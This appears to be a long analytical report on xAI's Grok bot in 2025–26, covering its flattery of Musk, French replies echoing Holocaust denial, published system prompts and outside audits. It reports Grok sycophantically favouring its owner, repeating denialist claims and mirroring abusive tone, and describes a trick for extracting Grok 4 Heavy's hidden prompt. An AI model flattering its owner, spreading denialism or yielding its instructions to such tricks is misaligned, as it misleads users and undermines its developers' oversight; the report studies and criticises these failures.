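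The remarks were not extremist. Grok cited Amnesty International and the Israeli rights group B'Tselem, both of which had concluded that Israel was committing genocide. It overstated its case by also citing the ICJ, which had ordered provisional measures but had not ruled on whether genocide was taking place. After the suspension, Grok gave a more cautious answer. Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025) summarises it as saying that the court had found a "plausible" risk, that intent was unproven and that war crimes were likely. xAI may have changed something in between, or the answer may have differed by chance. Nobody seems to have asked Grok the same question repeatedly before and after the suspension.

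The July repairs included a line telling Grok 4 to trust its own knowledge about itself, which is relevant to the confusion that followed the suspension. A model has no such knowledge of why X suspended it an hour ago, and the line did not tell it to admit this. The line may not have applied on X at all, because xAI had put it in a prompt file separate from the X bot's.

### Grok ranks Musk first

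xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, after trying it on live traffic for two weeks. By Wednesday 19 November X users were asking the bot to compare Musk with famous people, and Musk kept winning.

Grok wrote that Musk "edges out in holistic fitness" against the basketball player LeBron James. A user later asked whether it would have picked Peyton Manning, Ryan Leaf or Elon Musk as the first quarterback in the 1998 American football draft. Grok chose Musk, who has never played the sport professionally, over Manning, who became one of the best quarterbacks in its history. Briefly's *Grok insisted that Elon Musk is more fit when asked to choose*, an extract from Business Insider, gives both questions. Gizmodo's *11 Things Grok Says Elon Musk Does Better Than Anyone* quotes a reply comparing Musk with Jesus, in which Grok credited Jesus with "profound spiritual guidance" before turning to Musk's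 achievements.

On 20 November, Musk wrote that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". He added a crude insult to himself, which Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk* reprints. Adversarial prompting means wording a request to trick a model into output that its developer doesn't want. By then the praise was disappearing from X. Engadget asked xAI several questions, including why the posts had gone, and the company answered "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

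His explanation fits some of the questions. Asking a bot to choose among two quarterbacks and its owner is something of a trick question, and a model that tends to please users might answer with a joke. Gizmodo noted that such questions became extremely popular after its own article appeared, so many of the later and stranger examples came from people who knew what answers they would get. But one user asked a question that wasn't adversarial and didn't mention Musk, "who is the single greatest person in modern history", and Grok named him.

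Swapping the name in a question is a better test of whether users manipulated Grok than arguing over their motives. Gizmodo highlighted two questions about the fall of Rome, in which Grok accepted a view when the user attributed it to Musk and rejected the same view when the user attributed it to Bill Gates. VentureBeat reported that Grok was often far more critical when users replaced Musk with Gates or somebody else in otherwise identical prompts. These are users' screenshots, chosen because they were funny, and nobody counted the pairs in which Grok treated both men alike. But the prompts differed only in the name, so if users were manipulating Grok through their wording, the same wording should have worked for Gates.

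Other companies' chatbots did not favor Musk. According to Particle's *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*, Google's Gemini judged James clearly fitter than Musk, Anthropic's Claude expected the boxer Mike Tyson to knock Musk out quickly, and ChatGPT preferred Manning in the draft. These answers make it harder to call the questions tricks, but the comparison is lopsided because Musk doesn't own any of those chatbots. It would have been fairer to ask ChatGPT the same questions about OpenAI's chief executive.

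### Where the praise came from

xAI has not published a cause. The most useful clue is in The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, whose writer asked the private chatbot to compare the two men and got the answer that James "has a significantly better physique". As in July, then, the trouble seemed confined to the public bot. That would point to something specific to the bot, such as its prompt, the posts it retrieved or the version of the model behind it, rather than to a devotion to Musk that every copy of Grok had learned. It is one question, though, and "physique" is a narrower word than "fitness".

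The published prompts contained no obvious cause of the praise. The Verge found that xAI had updated them three days earlier, on 17 November, with additions that included a ban on "snarky one-liners". Particle describes a prompt change that stopped the model from using older posts by Grok, Musk and xAI as context for its answers, and presents it as a response to the embarrassment. If this change was part of the 17 November update, xAI made it before most of the praise appeared, and it did not prevent that praise. xAI may instead have made a second edit after 20 November. The dated versions on GitHub should show which explanation is right.

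The July line about "independent analysis", which Willison (2025) picked out as the most relevant change, might not have helped. As far as anyone has shown, Musk had not claimed to be fitter than LeBron James, so Grok had no stated belief of his to repeat. The clause about "past Grok" is more relevant, because once the praise had spread, a search for Musk and James would have returned Grok's own earlier replies. Those results could have prolonged the praise but don't explain how it started.

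The other possible cause is the new model. Engadget noted that the praise roughly coincided with the 4.1 update, and Know Your Meme lists a Gadgets360 article whose headline says that 4.1 is more prone to sycophancy and deception than its predecessor. Sycophancy, which normally means telling users what they seem to want to hear, explains the answer to the draft question fairly well. But the person who asked about the greatest figure in modern history had not indicated a preference for Musk, so the model would have had to assume one, perhaps from the many admiring posts about him on X.

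xAI never said publicly whether the fix to the underlying model that it promised in July, after the searches for Musk's views, had worked. A model with some leftover tendency to side with its owner, combined with a new version that was more eager to please, would produce roughly what users saw. This is a guess, and it does less well at explaining why the private chatbot favoured James.

### The French replies about Auschwitz

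The worst of the three episodes started on Monday 17 November, two days before the jokes about Musk spread. A French-speaking user tagged Grok under a post by a convicted Holocaust denier and neo-Nazi militant and, according to Euronews, asked whether the gas chambers had originally been built as disinfection areas to prevent disease.

Grok claimed in French that the plans of the crematoria at Auschwitz showed facilities designed for disinfection "with Zyklon B against typhus". Zyklon B was a cyanide-based pesticide. According to the JC (2025), a British Jewish newspaper, Grok added that the ventilation suited this purpose rather than mass executions. The newspaper noted that the reply resembled claims by the British Holocaust denier David Irving. Grok also cited cyanide residues. It blamed the survival of the "narrative" of homicidal gassing on what it claimed were laws suppressing reassessment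 and one-sided education, according to Briefly's *French authorities look into Holocaust denial posts from Elon Musk's Grok AI*. Other posts listed Jewish public figures, Adamson (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*.

Like most Holocaust denial of this type, the reply starts from something true. The camp did use Zyklon B to kill typhus-spreading lice in dedicated buildings. The SS used the same product to murder people in the gas chambers, where ventilation cleared the gas so that prisoners could remove the bodies. Deniers cite the higher cyanide residue in the delousing rooms than in the ruins of the gas chambers. That difference is expected, because killing lice takes a much higher concentration for much longer than killing people, and the ruins have stood in the rain since 1945. More than one million people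 died at Auschwitz-Birkenau.

The Auschwitz Memorial drew wider attention to the reply and objected on X that it distorted historical truth and broke the platform's rules. Heise's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok* describes an exchange between the memorial's account and the bot. Grok later posted that its answer had been false, UNB reported. Such a retraction does little to repair the damage, as the Steinberg thread had shown in July.

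The original reply was still visible at 18:00 GMT on Wednesday 19 November, according to *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*, but later disappeared. By that time on Wednesday, Paris prosecutors had added it to an existing investigation of X. The Holocaust denial stayed up for about two days despite a museum's public complaint, whereas much of the praise of Musk was gone by Thursday, within about a day of going viral. Someone at xAI or X may have noticed the English posts sooner, which would reflect poorly on the round-the-clock monitoring that xAI promised in May.

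xAI appears to have given no public explanation of the French reply. The Musk episode at least drew a post from its owner.

### Why the July repairs did not stop it

Of the three episodes, the July repairs should have prevented the French Holocaust replies. xAI had blamed the July replies on an instruction to match a thread's tone, and said it had tested the removal of that instruction on the July threads. The November replies also came in an extremist thread, which began with a denier's post and included a question containing a denier's argument. If the instruction was still absent in November, removing it was not enough to prevent such replies.

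One explanation for the French replies is that a model will often go along with its context without being told to. The July instructions could have strengthened that tendency without creating it. Another possible explanation is live search. A French search for crematorium plans and cyanide residues is likely to turn up denialist pages, because deniers care about those details more than anybody else. As recently as September, Grok had repeated a false claim from an X account impersonating a television station, naming an innocent Canadian as the killer of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

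The ban on hate speech could also easily have missed the reply, which contained no slur or praise of Hitler and read like a dry technical note. The revised July prompt's demand for "empirical evidence" would not have helped much either, because this kind of denialism consists largely of what looks like empirical evidence, such as floor plans, chemical measurements and ventilation details. A model that checks only whether a claim comes with technical detail will find plenty. It also needs to retain the fact that historians have examined these arguments and found them worthless.

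The reply's complaint about laws and one-sided education also resembles Grok's doubts in May about the Holocaust death toll, since both treat the established history as an official story. In May, the "white genocide" edit of the day before was an obvious possible cause, but no comparable edit is known for November. Either xAI's ordinary instructions, which had long told Grok not to defer to mainstream authority, were enough to produce such replies occasionally, or the underlying model had learned to give them.

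A change of model or prompt may also explain the reply, which dates from 17 November, the same day as the release of Grok 4.1 and the update to the published prompts. Nobody outside xAI knows which model or prompt was running when the bot answered, and some users were already talking to 4.1 before its release, during the two-week trial. Anyone with access to the old versions could easily test this by putting the same French question under the same post to each of them a few hundred times.

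Language may have mattered too. Most outside testing of Grok in 2025 was in English. If xAI also tested mainly in English, its checks would have been more likely to miss a harmful reply in French, but the company hasn't said which languages they cover.

Grok still relied on partisan sources in 2026. In April, its replies on X described two candidates for governor of Kyoto as tied in a newspaper's poll, although the newspaper's article showed the incumbent ahead. An election observer traced the mistake to a right-wing account that supported the challenger.

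## What xAI's published prompts revealed and what they left out

Outsiders who tried to explain Grok's replies after May 2025 relied heavily on xAI's public GitHub repository, grok-prompts. xAI promised the repository late on 15 May and had opened it by 16 May, the date on a Chinese developer's translation of the files. It showed only the instructions that xAI copied into it.

### What xAI published

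The first files covered the Grok 3 chat assistant, the DeepSearch research feature, "Grok Explain" on X, and the @grok bot. By November 2025 the repository also held prompts for Grok 4 and the text that xAI inserts before developers' instructions in the API, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies. A test run through the API may therefore include some of xAI's wording as well as the tester's.

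The files xAI published are templates written in Jinja, a language for text with conditions in it. In the chat assistant's file, the line about searching the web and X is omitted if a setting called disable_search is on, and the passage about remembering earlier conversations appears only if enable_memory is on. xAI's own software, which is not in the repository, chooses these settings and assembles the final prompt.

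Reporters first noticed the instruction to be sceptical. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* highlighted the words "extremely skeptical", and the May version of the prompt also told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. xAI had approved this text, unlike the edit that led to the South Africa replies.

On 15 May, Grok called itself "skeptical" of the Holocaust death toll "without primary evidence". The scepticism could have come from the ordinary prompt. The demand for primary evidence looks more like the unauthorized edit, at least in the version that Grok recited to users. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quotes that version at length, including an order to "highlight the need for more primary data". If the recitation is genuine, some of the edit may still have been in force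 that day. The published prompt history can't settle this because xAI never added the edited prompt to it. For the same reason, Kröger and Barkett couldn't use the edited prompt in their experiments, for which they wanted a real example of a biased prompt.

### What outsiders could do with it

In July, publishing the prompts worked roughly as intended. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* timed the new lines to 7:01 PM Eastern on Sunday 6 July. NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* quoted both lines and dated them to "the past day". If that date is accurate, NBC News had the wording several hours before the code update that xAI later blamed. In May, reporters had waited more than a day for xAI to admit that a prompt was involved, and they never saw the wording.

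The AI Futures Project had argued in its essay that the prompt is the easiest place for a rogue employee to bias a chatbot, and that publishing the prompt prevents them from doing so secretly. This is true of someone who has to go through the published file, but publication helps less when the company itself wants the change. xAI added the "politically incorrect" line openly and reporters quoted it, yet it stayed in the prompt until after Grok had praised Hitler.

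Publication also let people test Grok with its old prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how *New York Times* reporters ran the model through the API with system prompts that xAI had used at different times, then compared its answers to 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. This isolates the effect of the wording well, because the reporters could keep the questions the same and change only the prompt. It recreates the old Grok less well, because it leaves out the thread context and whatever the bot had found on X. It also misses any fine-tuning between versions unless the API still offers the earlier model. The method therefore couldn't explain the replies from the first weekend in July that seem to predate the published edit.

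Kröger and Barkett used the Grok 4 prompt to check that their test for changed instructions worked on a realistic prompt. Their other prompts were short and invented, often a sentence or two, while xAI's was long and complicated. They wrote one altered version of the Grok 4 prompt, so their perfect score shows only that the test can detect one fairly blunt change.

The same test could check whether the published prompt matches the one Grok is actually running. Levin and colleagues devised it for a similar purpose, to find out whether a service was using a known prompt. A tester would give Grok the published prompt through the API and compare the answers with those from the Grok app. To see whether a difference is more than chance, the tester would repeatedly shuffle the answers to each question between the two sets and compare the sets again. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce sets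 as different as the real ones, something probably differs between the app and the published version.

If the Grok app's replies differed from those produced with the published prompt, the difference between the live and published prompts might still be trivial. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt can produce a detectable shift, and Grok's live prompt may contain the user's name and location. The comparison would also require the same model and the same access to search. A match would therefore be fairly reassuring, but a mismatch would prove little without more work. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Grok.

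### What the repository left out

The biggest omission was the text that xAI blamed for Grok's July replies. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about not being afraid to offend the politically correct was nowhere in the published history. xAI said the retired instructions came in through code upstream of the bot, which could explain their absence, since the repository held only templates. Someone who checked GitHub on the morning of 8 July would have found the "politically incorrect" line but none of the retired instructions, and would reasonably have blamed that line.

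The history gives some evidence of when xAI retired the old instructions. The phrase "extremely skeptical" appears in both those instructions and the prompts that xAI published in May, so part of the old text was in ordinary use that spring. The sentence Willison looked for was missing from the May prompts. Either xAI had dropped it before mid-May and kept the rest, or the first public copy was incomplete. The first explanation seems more likely, since xAI had little reason in May to hide a sentence that sounded like its own advertising.

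Willison thought that xAI should update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, because copying by hand was "clearly not adequate for the job". Automatic copying would include template edits that staff might forget to publish, but it would not have revealed the July fault unless xAI also published the assembled text that the model received.

The missing prompt for Grok 4 Heavy was a smaller gap. Willison could not establish why the chatbot wouldn't show it, but the X user @0xSMW got some text out by asking Heavy to replace the formatting tags with underscores. That text began "You are Grok, a curious AI", while ordinary Grok 4's prompt began "You are Grok 4 built by xAI". Heavy may have had its own prompt, or it may have found an older Grok prompt on the web. A published file would have shown which. The Future of Life Institute's November list has an entry for Grok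 4 on Grok.com and X, but none for Heavy.

The optional personas were also missing from that list. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing their prompts, which xAI had not released voluntarily. The personas included a romantic anime character called Ani, a therapist, a doctor and a conspiracy theorist. xAI had instructed the conspiracy theorist to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. Users had to choose this persona, so it doesn't explain anything the @grok bot posted. But its prompt is a clearer instruction to produce conspiratorial replies than anything known from the repository.

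### The return of the "politically incorrect" line

xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on the evening of 8 July, and within a week people were reading it in Grok's prompts again. The reports are confusing because they concern different products.

The Verge's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, published on 15 July, describes the line as "briefly removed before being re-added in recent days" but doesn't specify whose prompt it means. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports finding the line on GitHub after that day's fix, alongside the new one about "independent analysis". Together, the two articles could suggest that xAI put the line back on 15 July as part of the fix.

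The line was already in the copy of Grok 4's prompt that Willison saved just after midnight on 11 July, about a day after Grok 4 came out. The chatbot had recited the prompt to him, which is weak evidence alone, but the wording matches what MediaPost later read on GitHub. Willison and The Decoder both noted that Grok 4's prompt had the line although xAI had removed it from Grok 3's.

| Date in 2025 | Prompt | The line |
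|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Grok 3, the model then behind the @grok bot | Added |
| 8 July | Grok 3 | Removed |
| 11 July | Grok 4 chat | Present |
| After the 12 July apology | Probably the @grok bot | Present, but requiring "empirical evidence" |
| 15 July | Grok 4 chat, after the fix | Present |
| September | Grok 4, as Kröger and Barkett printed it | Present |

The line was probably never removed from Grok 4's prompt. It may have been there from launch, and the 15 July fix did not change it. "Re-added" accurately describes only the bot's prompt, where the line returned in a stricter form.

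xAI has not explained why it kept in one prompt what it had just deleted from another. Someone may have written the Grok 4 prompt before 8 July and forgotten to carry the deletion across, which would fit a company that copied its prompts by hand. Or xAI may have decided that the line was harmless without the retired instructions. The September copy favours the second explanation, because by then the company had had weeks to correct an oversight. It also adds a little to the case against the line as the sole cause of the July posts, though Grok 4 was a different model, and people mostly used that prompt in private.

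### Other companies, then and now

For a few months xAI was unusually open about its prompts. Of the major companies The Verge checked in May 2025, only xAI and Anthropic had made theirs public. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in November and found that only the same two had done so. The other six (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) had published nothing about the system prompts of their leading models.

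Anthropic had started publishing prompts earlier, in August 2024, with those for Claude's website and mobile apps. It left out the API and the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. xAI covered more kinds of product, including a public bot, and published its prompts on GitHub, which kept each version automatically. Anthropic posts its prompts on a web page, which Willison later had to split into separate files with invented dates before he could compare versions the same way.

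The Future of Life Institute credited xAI with "regularly" releasing the full text of the prompts used across its products, which overstated xAI's disclosure even then. xAI had left out the persona prompts, and an autumn copy of its GitHub page shows no change to the prompts between 2 September and late October, while the company was updating its software for developers.

The repository was last updated on 18 November 2025, a day after the date on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The card mentions an earlier one for Grok 4, so xAI did eventually produce the kind of document whose absence The Decoder had noted in July. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry on a site that tracks software projects, rated the maintainers "Inactive" in about May 2026, though its summary on the same page called the repository "actively updated". A September 2026 copy of SpaceXAI's GitHub page still showed 18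 November as the last update, although the company had updated two other repositories there as recently as 10 September. Open issues, where users report problems or ask for changes, had risen from 46 to 66 since the previous autumn.

xAI has not kept the repository current. It has released at least two newer versions of the model, Grok 4.2 and Grok 4.3, without adding to it. In 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. The code for xAI's programming tool, Grok Build, which it released in July 2026, does include a prompt, as Willison noted, but that prompt doesn't help explain Grok's replies on X.

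xAI last updated the repository on 18 November, so it contains no later prompt changes. Either xAI made the change that Particle linked to Grok's praise of Musk that month before most of the praise appeared, or Particle saw the change somewhere else. If xAI edited the prompt after 18 November in response to Grok's French replies about Auschwitz, the repository does not include that edit.

Without official copies, people rely on extracted ones. *System Prompts Leaks*, a community collection, includes prompts for Grok 4.2 and recent OpenAI and Google models. Such collections can show roughly what a company tells its model to do, but the text isn't confirmed by the company and the edits aren't reliably dated. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, reports that most developers still keep their prompts confidential and that some instruct their models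 to refuse requests for them.

Regulators may see more than the public does. The European Union's voluntary AI code of practice asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office on each model covered by the code's safety chapter. Reporters would still depend on xAI to publish its prompt changes.

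## What outside studies of Grok's replies measured

xAI's published prompts show part of what the company told Grok to do, but not how much difference the instructions made. *The New York Times* measured that in September 2025 by putting the same political questions to Grok under a series of its old prompts. Academic researchers later turned to the public record and collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving the @grok bot. Their figures look reassuring, partly because they contain almost nothing like the replies that made the news in July.

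### The New York Times test

The reporters repeatedly asked Grok the 41 questions from NORC, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) mentions thousands of answers, which should have averaged out much of the random variation between them.

By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData, a data-visualisation site, quotes both figures from the newspaper. Of the 41 questions, at least 21 went right and roughly 14 went left, so very few stayed where they were. Answers on social topics moved further left, although The Decoder's report that Grok "still leaned left" on them makes it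 sound as if they had not moved. heise online noted that the gap between subject areas had widened.

Musk presumably did not ask for that. Grok may have generalised its instructions to distrust official and media sources into a suspicion of authority. Someone suspicious of authority might want less regulation of both business and abortion, and a survey would score the first answer as right-wing and the second as left-wing. This doesn't obviously explain the answers on discrimination, though. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who told the *Times* that Grok is "not that easy to control". He pointed out that it still criticised Musk every day.

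heise online reports that Grok's answers became more conservative between May and July, except that the first update after the "MechaHitler" posts moved them significantly to the left. Days later that shift was undone. The update was presumably the one on the evening of 8 July in which xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line. If so, the answers moved right when xAI added the line and left when xAI removed it, which is stronger evidence that the line mattered than a single before-and-after comparison. The later move to the right is harder to attribute to one instruction, because by 11 July xAI had also told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media".

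Some individual answers changed completely. On 8 July, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. Three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there were two.

When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok replied under the prompt of 16 May that it could not answer "without neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it replied that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

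In June, the live bot had given a different answer from either of these, saying that more of the violence had come from the right. Musk called that reply "parroting legacy media", although Gold pointed out in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok had cited government sources such as the Department of Homeland Security. Unless xAI had changed the prompt substantially between mid-May and June, the answers probably differed because the live bot could search for the statistics that Grok, in the test, said it lacked. The recreated May version was therefore probably more evasive than the one people were using, so the change by July depends on the starting point. Grok went from giving no answer to blaming the left if the starting point is the test, and from blaming the right to blaming the left if it is the live bot on X.

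### What the test isolates

The *Times* result is better evidence of a political shift than the pairs of screenshots people posted in July, because the reporters could change the prompt while keeping the questions the same.

But xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the period. If the reporters ran every prompt on one model, the 11 July result shows how the new wording affected that model, which may not be the one X users were talking to. If they switched models when xAI did, the result combines the effects of the new wording and the new model.

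The test also provides little evidence about Grok's praise of Hitler. The retired instructions were never in the published prompts, so no prompt in that history matches the one the bot was running on 8 July. A political survey is a poor way to look for extremism, since a question about taxes is unlikely to elicit it. The "politically incorrect" line could have changed Grok's opinions on taxes with or without causing the antisemitic posts.

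Another difficulty in repeating the test on later prompts is that Grok may refuse the question format. The Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett printed in September 2025 allows Grok to ignore the restrictions in subjective political questions that force "a certain format or partisan response" and give a non-partisan answer. Many survey questions force a choice from a fixed list, so a survey might now measure how often Grok refuses the format as much as what its opinions are.

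The reporters also tested what The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, much as ChatGPT or Gemini did. The Decoder concluded that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. That conclusion is fair for the answers that moved right, since xAI wrote the prompts and Musk had announced what he wanted, but it is less convincing for the third of answers that moved left.

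On these questions, the model without its prompt was about as neutral as its competitors, which bears on Musk's complaint of 12 July that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. Musk might not accept that as a defence, because he thinks ChatGPT is politically slanted too. The model may also not have been entirely unprompted, as xAI's repository later included text that the company inserts ahead of developers' own instructions in the API.

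WBUR describes another change, this time in the live bot. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became "low fertility rates", one of his main concerns. A prompt edit is the obvious explanation, because retraining a model overnight is unlikely. But Musk's objection could also have influenced the answer directly. By morning, a search of X for the question would have turned it up, and anyone asking in the same thread would have passed it to the bot as context. A test through the API avoids this problem because the reporters control everything the model reads except what xAI adds.

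### Toxic replies in a sample of public conversations

For *@GROKSET* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected 182,707 conversation threads from X, containing 1,098,394 posts by users and the @grok bot between March and early October 2025. They found that users often asked Grok to settle arguments and mostly did not use it as a general assistant. The largest topics included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and racial disparities. When one user asked it to choose between three Nigerian politicians on competence and credibility, Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". A political slant like the one the *Times* measured would therefore appear in many ordinary replies, but a search for abusive language would not find it.

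The researchers searched for abusive language by running Grok's replies through Detoxify, an open-source program that scores text from 0 to 1 for several kinds of toxicity. It flagged 366 replies, and three of the researchers read them all. The flagged replies were 0.09% of the total, which implies that the dataset contains about 400,000 replies by Grok.

| Category | Score needed | Replies flagged |
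|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | 0.90 | 117 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.90 | 0 |
| Obscenity | 0.60 | 150 |
| Threat | 0.90 | 0 |
| Insult | 0.90 | 63 |
| Identity attack | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.66 | 36 |

Users prompted most of these replies either by asking Grok to take on a persona or by using a tone that Grok then mirrored. In one thread, a user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal into English, with swearing, in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and Grok did so. In another, a user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, then swore at Grok and used a slur. Grok explained correctly that heat acts on the muscle proteins, and swore throughout.

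Migliarini and colleagues call this "shallow alignment", meaning that the model treats a style as an instruction to follow, even when its safety training should make it avoid that style. Their examples are mostly vulgar rather than dangerous, and a reply in the style of Snoop Dogg probably didn't harm the person who asked for it. But the same two routes led to much worse replies in July, when users asked Grok for violent fantasies about Will Stancil and the bot joined in with hostile threads.

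xAI blamed Grok's July replies on a restored instruction to match the tone of a post. That instruction was back in the prompt for only 16 hours, and the dataset can't contain enough conversations from those hours to account for most of the 366 replies, so Grok evidently mirrored its users' tone at other times too. It may still have been following an instruction on some of those occasions, because xAI once used the restored lines routinely and hasn't said when it stopped. One of the insults, which opens "Yo, dipshit", dates from 17 March, before xAI had published any prompts. Counting the flagged replies by month would show whether the mirroring continued after mid-May, when the published prompts no longer contained some of the old wording, but the researchers gave only the total.

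Grok also resisted provocation in some of the threads the researchers reprint. One user asked how a character from a Japanese cartoon would deal with "Jewish subversion" once she became queen. The user took the antisemitic premise for granted and asked only for the remedy, as in the question that led Grok to name Hitler. Grok wrote about the character's bravery and said she wouldn't be "dealing with conspiracy stuff". The researchers found that Grok usually handled trolls this way, steering them to something harmless and rarely confronting them or refusing outright.

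### The missing identity attacks

An identity attack is abuse aimed at people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or ethnicity. Grok posted many on 8 July, in the middle of the period the dataset covers, but the table has none. The researchers describe severe violations as "virtually nonexistent". They warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they collected the data, so their rate is a lower bound.

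Deletion is certainly part of the explanation. xAI was removing posts by the evening of 8 July, and a dataset of public posts can include only those still public when researchers retrieved them. *Asking Grok* found 452,045 replies by Grok but could use only 169,137 of them (37%). It dropped the rest because its researchers could not retrieve the reply or the question, or for other reasons, such as Grok having started the thread. Migliarini and colleagues, by contrast, kept threads with gaps in them, and about 90% of their threads were complete. This preserves more of the surrounding conversation but does not recover Grok's deleted replies.

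The July sample was also small. In most months the researchers took up to 300 conversations from every six-hour period, but they cut this to about 150 in July and the first week of August while they adjusted their software. The retired instructions ran for 16 hours, or just under three of those periods, so the sample includes at most about 450 conversations from that time.

The U.S. senators' figure for one antisemitic trope on 8 July is very roughly 0.4% of the bot's replies in an hour. At that rate, a sample of 450 conversations would contain about two examples and could easily miss both by chance. If the bot was several times less busy in July, the sample should have contained perhaps five or ten. The count of zero would then be hard to explain without deletions or a failure of the classifier.

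The classifier could well have missed identity attacks because of how the researchers used it. A reply first needed a general toxicity score above 0.90. The software then checked for severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks, in that order, and recorded only the first category that fitted. A reply that insulted someone for being Jewish would have counted as an insult if it scored high enough, and one that added a swear word could have counted as obscene at a score of only 0.60. The figures in the table add up to 366, so each reply appears under only one heading. The finding of zero identity attacks is therefore much weaker than it appears, because it means only that no reply got past the first four categories and then qualified as an identity attack.

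The general test would probably have missed many of the July posts anyway, because programs like Detoxify mostly respond to hostile wording. "Adolf Hitler, no question" contains no insult or obscenity, and its meaning depends on the question before it. The remark about Steinberg's surname is antisemitic because of how neo-Nazis use the phrase, which isn't clear from the words alone. Researchers could easily run the text of the surviving screenshots from 8 July through the same software to see how many posts it flags.

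The study was also limited by language. The researchers used one Detoxify model for English and another for Spanish, Russian, French, Italian, Turkish and Portuguese. Neither was meant to judge Polish, the language of the replies about Donald Tusk that led Poland to complain to the European Commission.

The 0.09% figure is a reasonable estimate of how often Grok's surviving public replies were crude. It could be too high or too low as an estimate of extremist replies, because most of the replies it counts aren't extremist and the count would have left out most of those that were.

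### Audits since July

Between August and October 2025, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama for antisemitism in more than 25,000 chats. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes three areas of testing, divided into 37 narrower topics: classic anti-Jewish tropes, bias against Zionism or Zionists, and extremist narratives from across the political spectrum. Human and AI graders scored the replies on whether the model recognised and rebutted the harmful idea.

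The ADL ranked Grok last of six AI models at detecting antisemitism, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. Claude came first with 80 out of 100. All six models had gaps, and they generally did better at rejecting old tropes, such as the claim that Jews control the media, than at countering extremist material.

The League's test is the best evidence that Grok's weakness in this area outlasted the July repairs, because the testing began after xAI had deleted the retired instructions. The press release doesn't identify which version of Grok the League tested, but the dates rule out Grok 4.1, which came out in November. The League found Grok unusually poor at rebutting such material before the French replies about Auschwitz appeared.

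The score does not measure how often Grok would praise Hitler on X. The League set out to imitate average users, "not bad actors", but the worst July replies came in threads full of bad actors. A model also loses marks both for volunteering a hateful theory and for failing to object to one, which are different failures. Many people dispute that opposition to Zionism is antisemitic, so a model could lose marks in the part of the index on Zionism for answers they consider legitimate political argument. Grok's marks in the anti-Jewish and extremist areas are more relevant to the July posts than its overall rank.

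The models' performance varied widely with the type of request. On average, they did best on survey questions and worst when the League asked them to summarise documents. In summaries they sometimes supplied arguments for a hateful theory without indicating that anything was wrong with it. This is also a reason to be careful with the *Times* result, since models may give their most cautious answers to survey questions. The @grok bot's usual work is closer to summarising, because users tag it under somebody else's post and ask what to make of it.

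Tests of later versions cover broader subjects. EuroSafeAI, a group with a site at the University of Toronto, scores models on criteria drawn from the EU's AI Act and European human-rights law. Its *Research Output* gives Grok 4.1 Fast 66 out of 100 and ranks the newer Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent 17th and last, with 60. Nearly all of the drop came from one component, which fell from 87 to 68, while the others changed by two points or less. The lower score is a reason not to assume that each release behaves better than the last. But the index doesn't isolate antisemitism, and the multi-agent version may differ from 4.1 Fast in more than age.

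In May 2026 Forum AI published a study of how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. Both figures combine all four chatbots, so they don't show how Grok compared with the others. The 90% figure also counts an answer with a poor source as a failure, even if it was accurate and unbiased.

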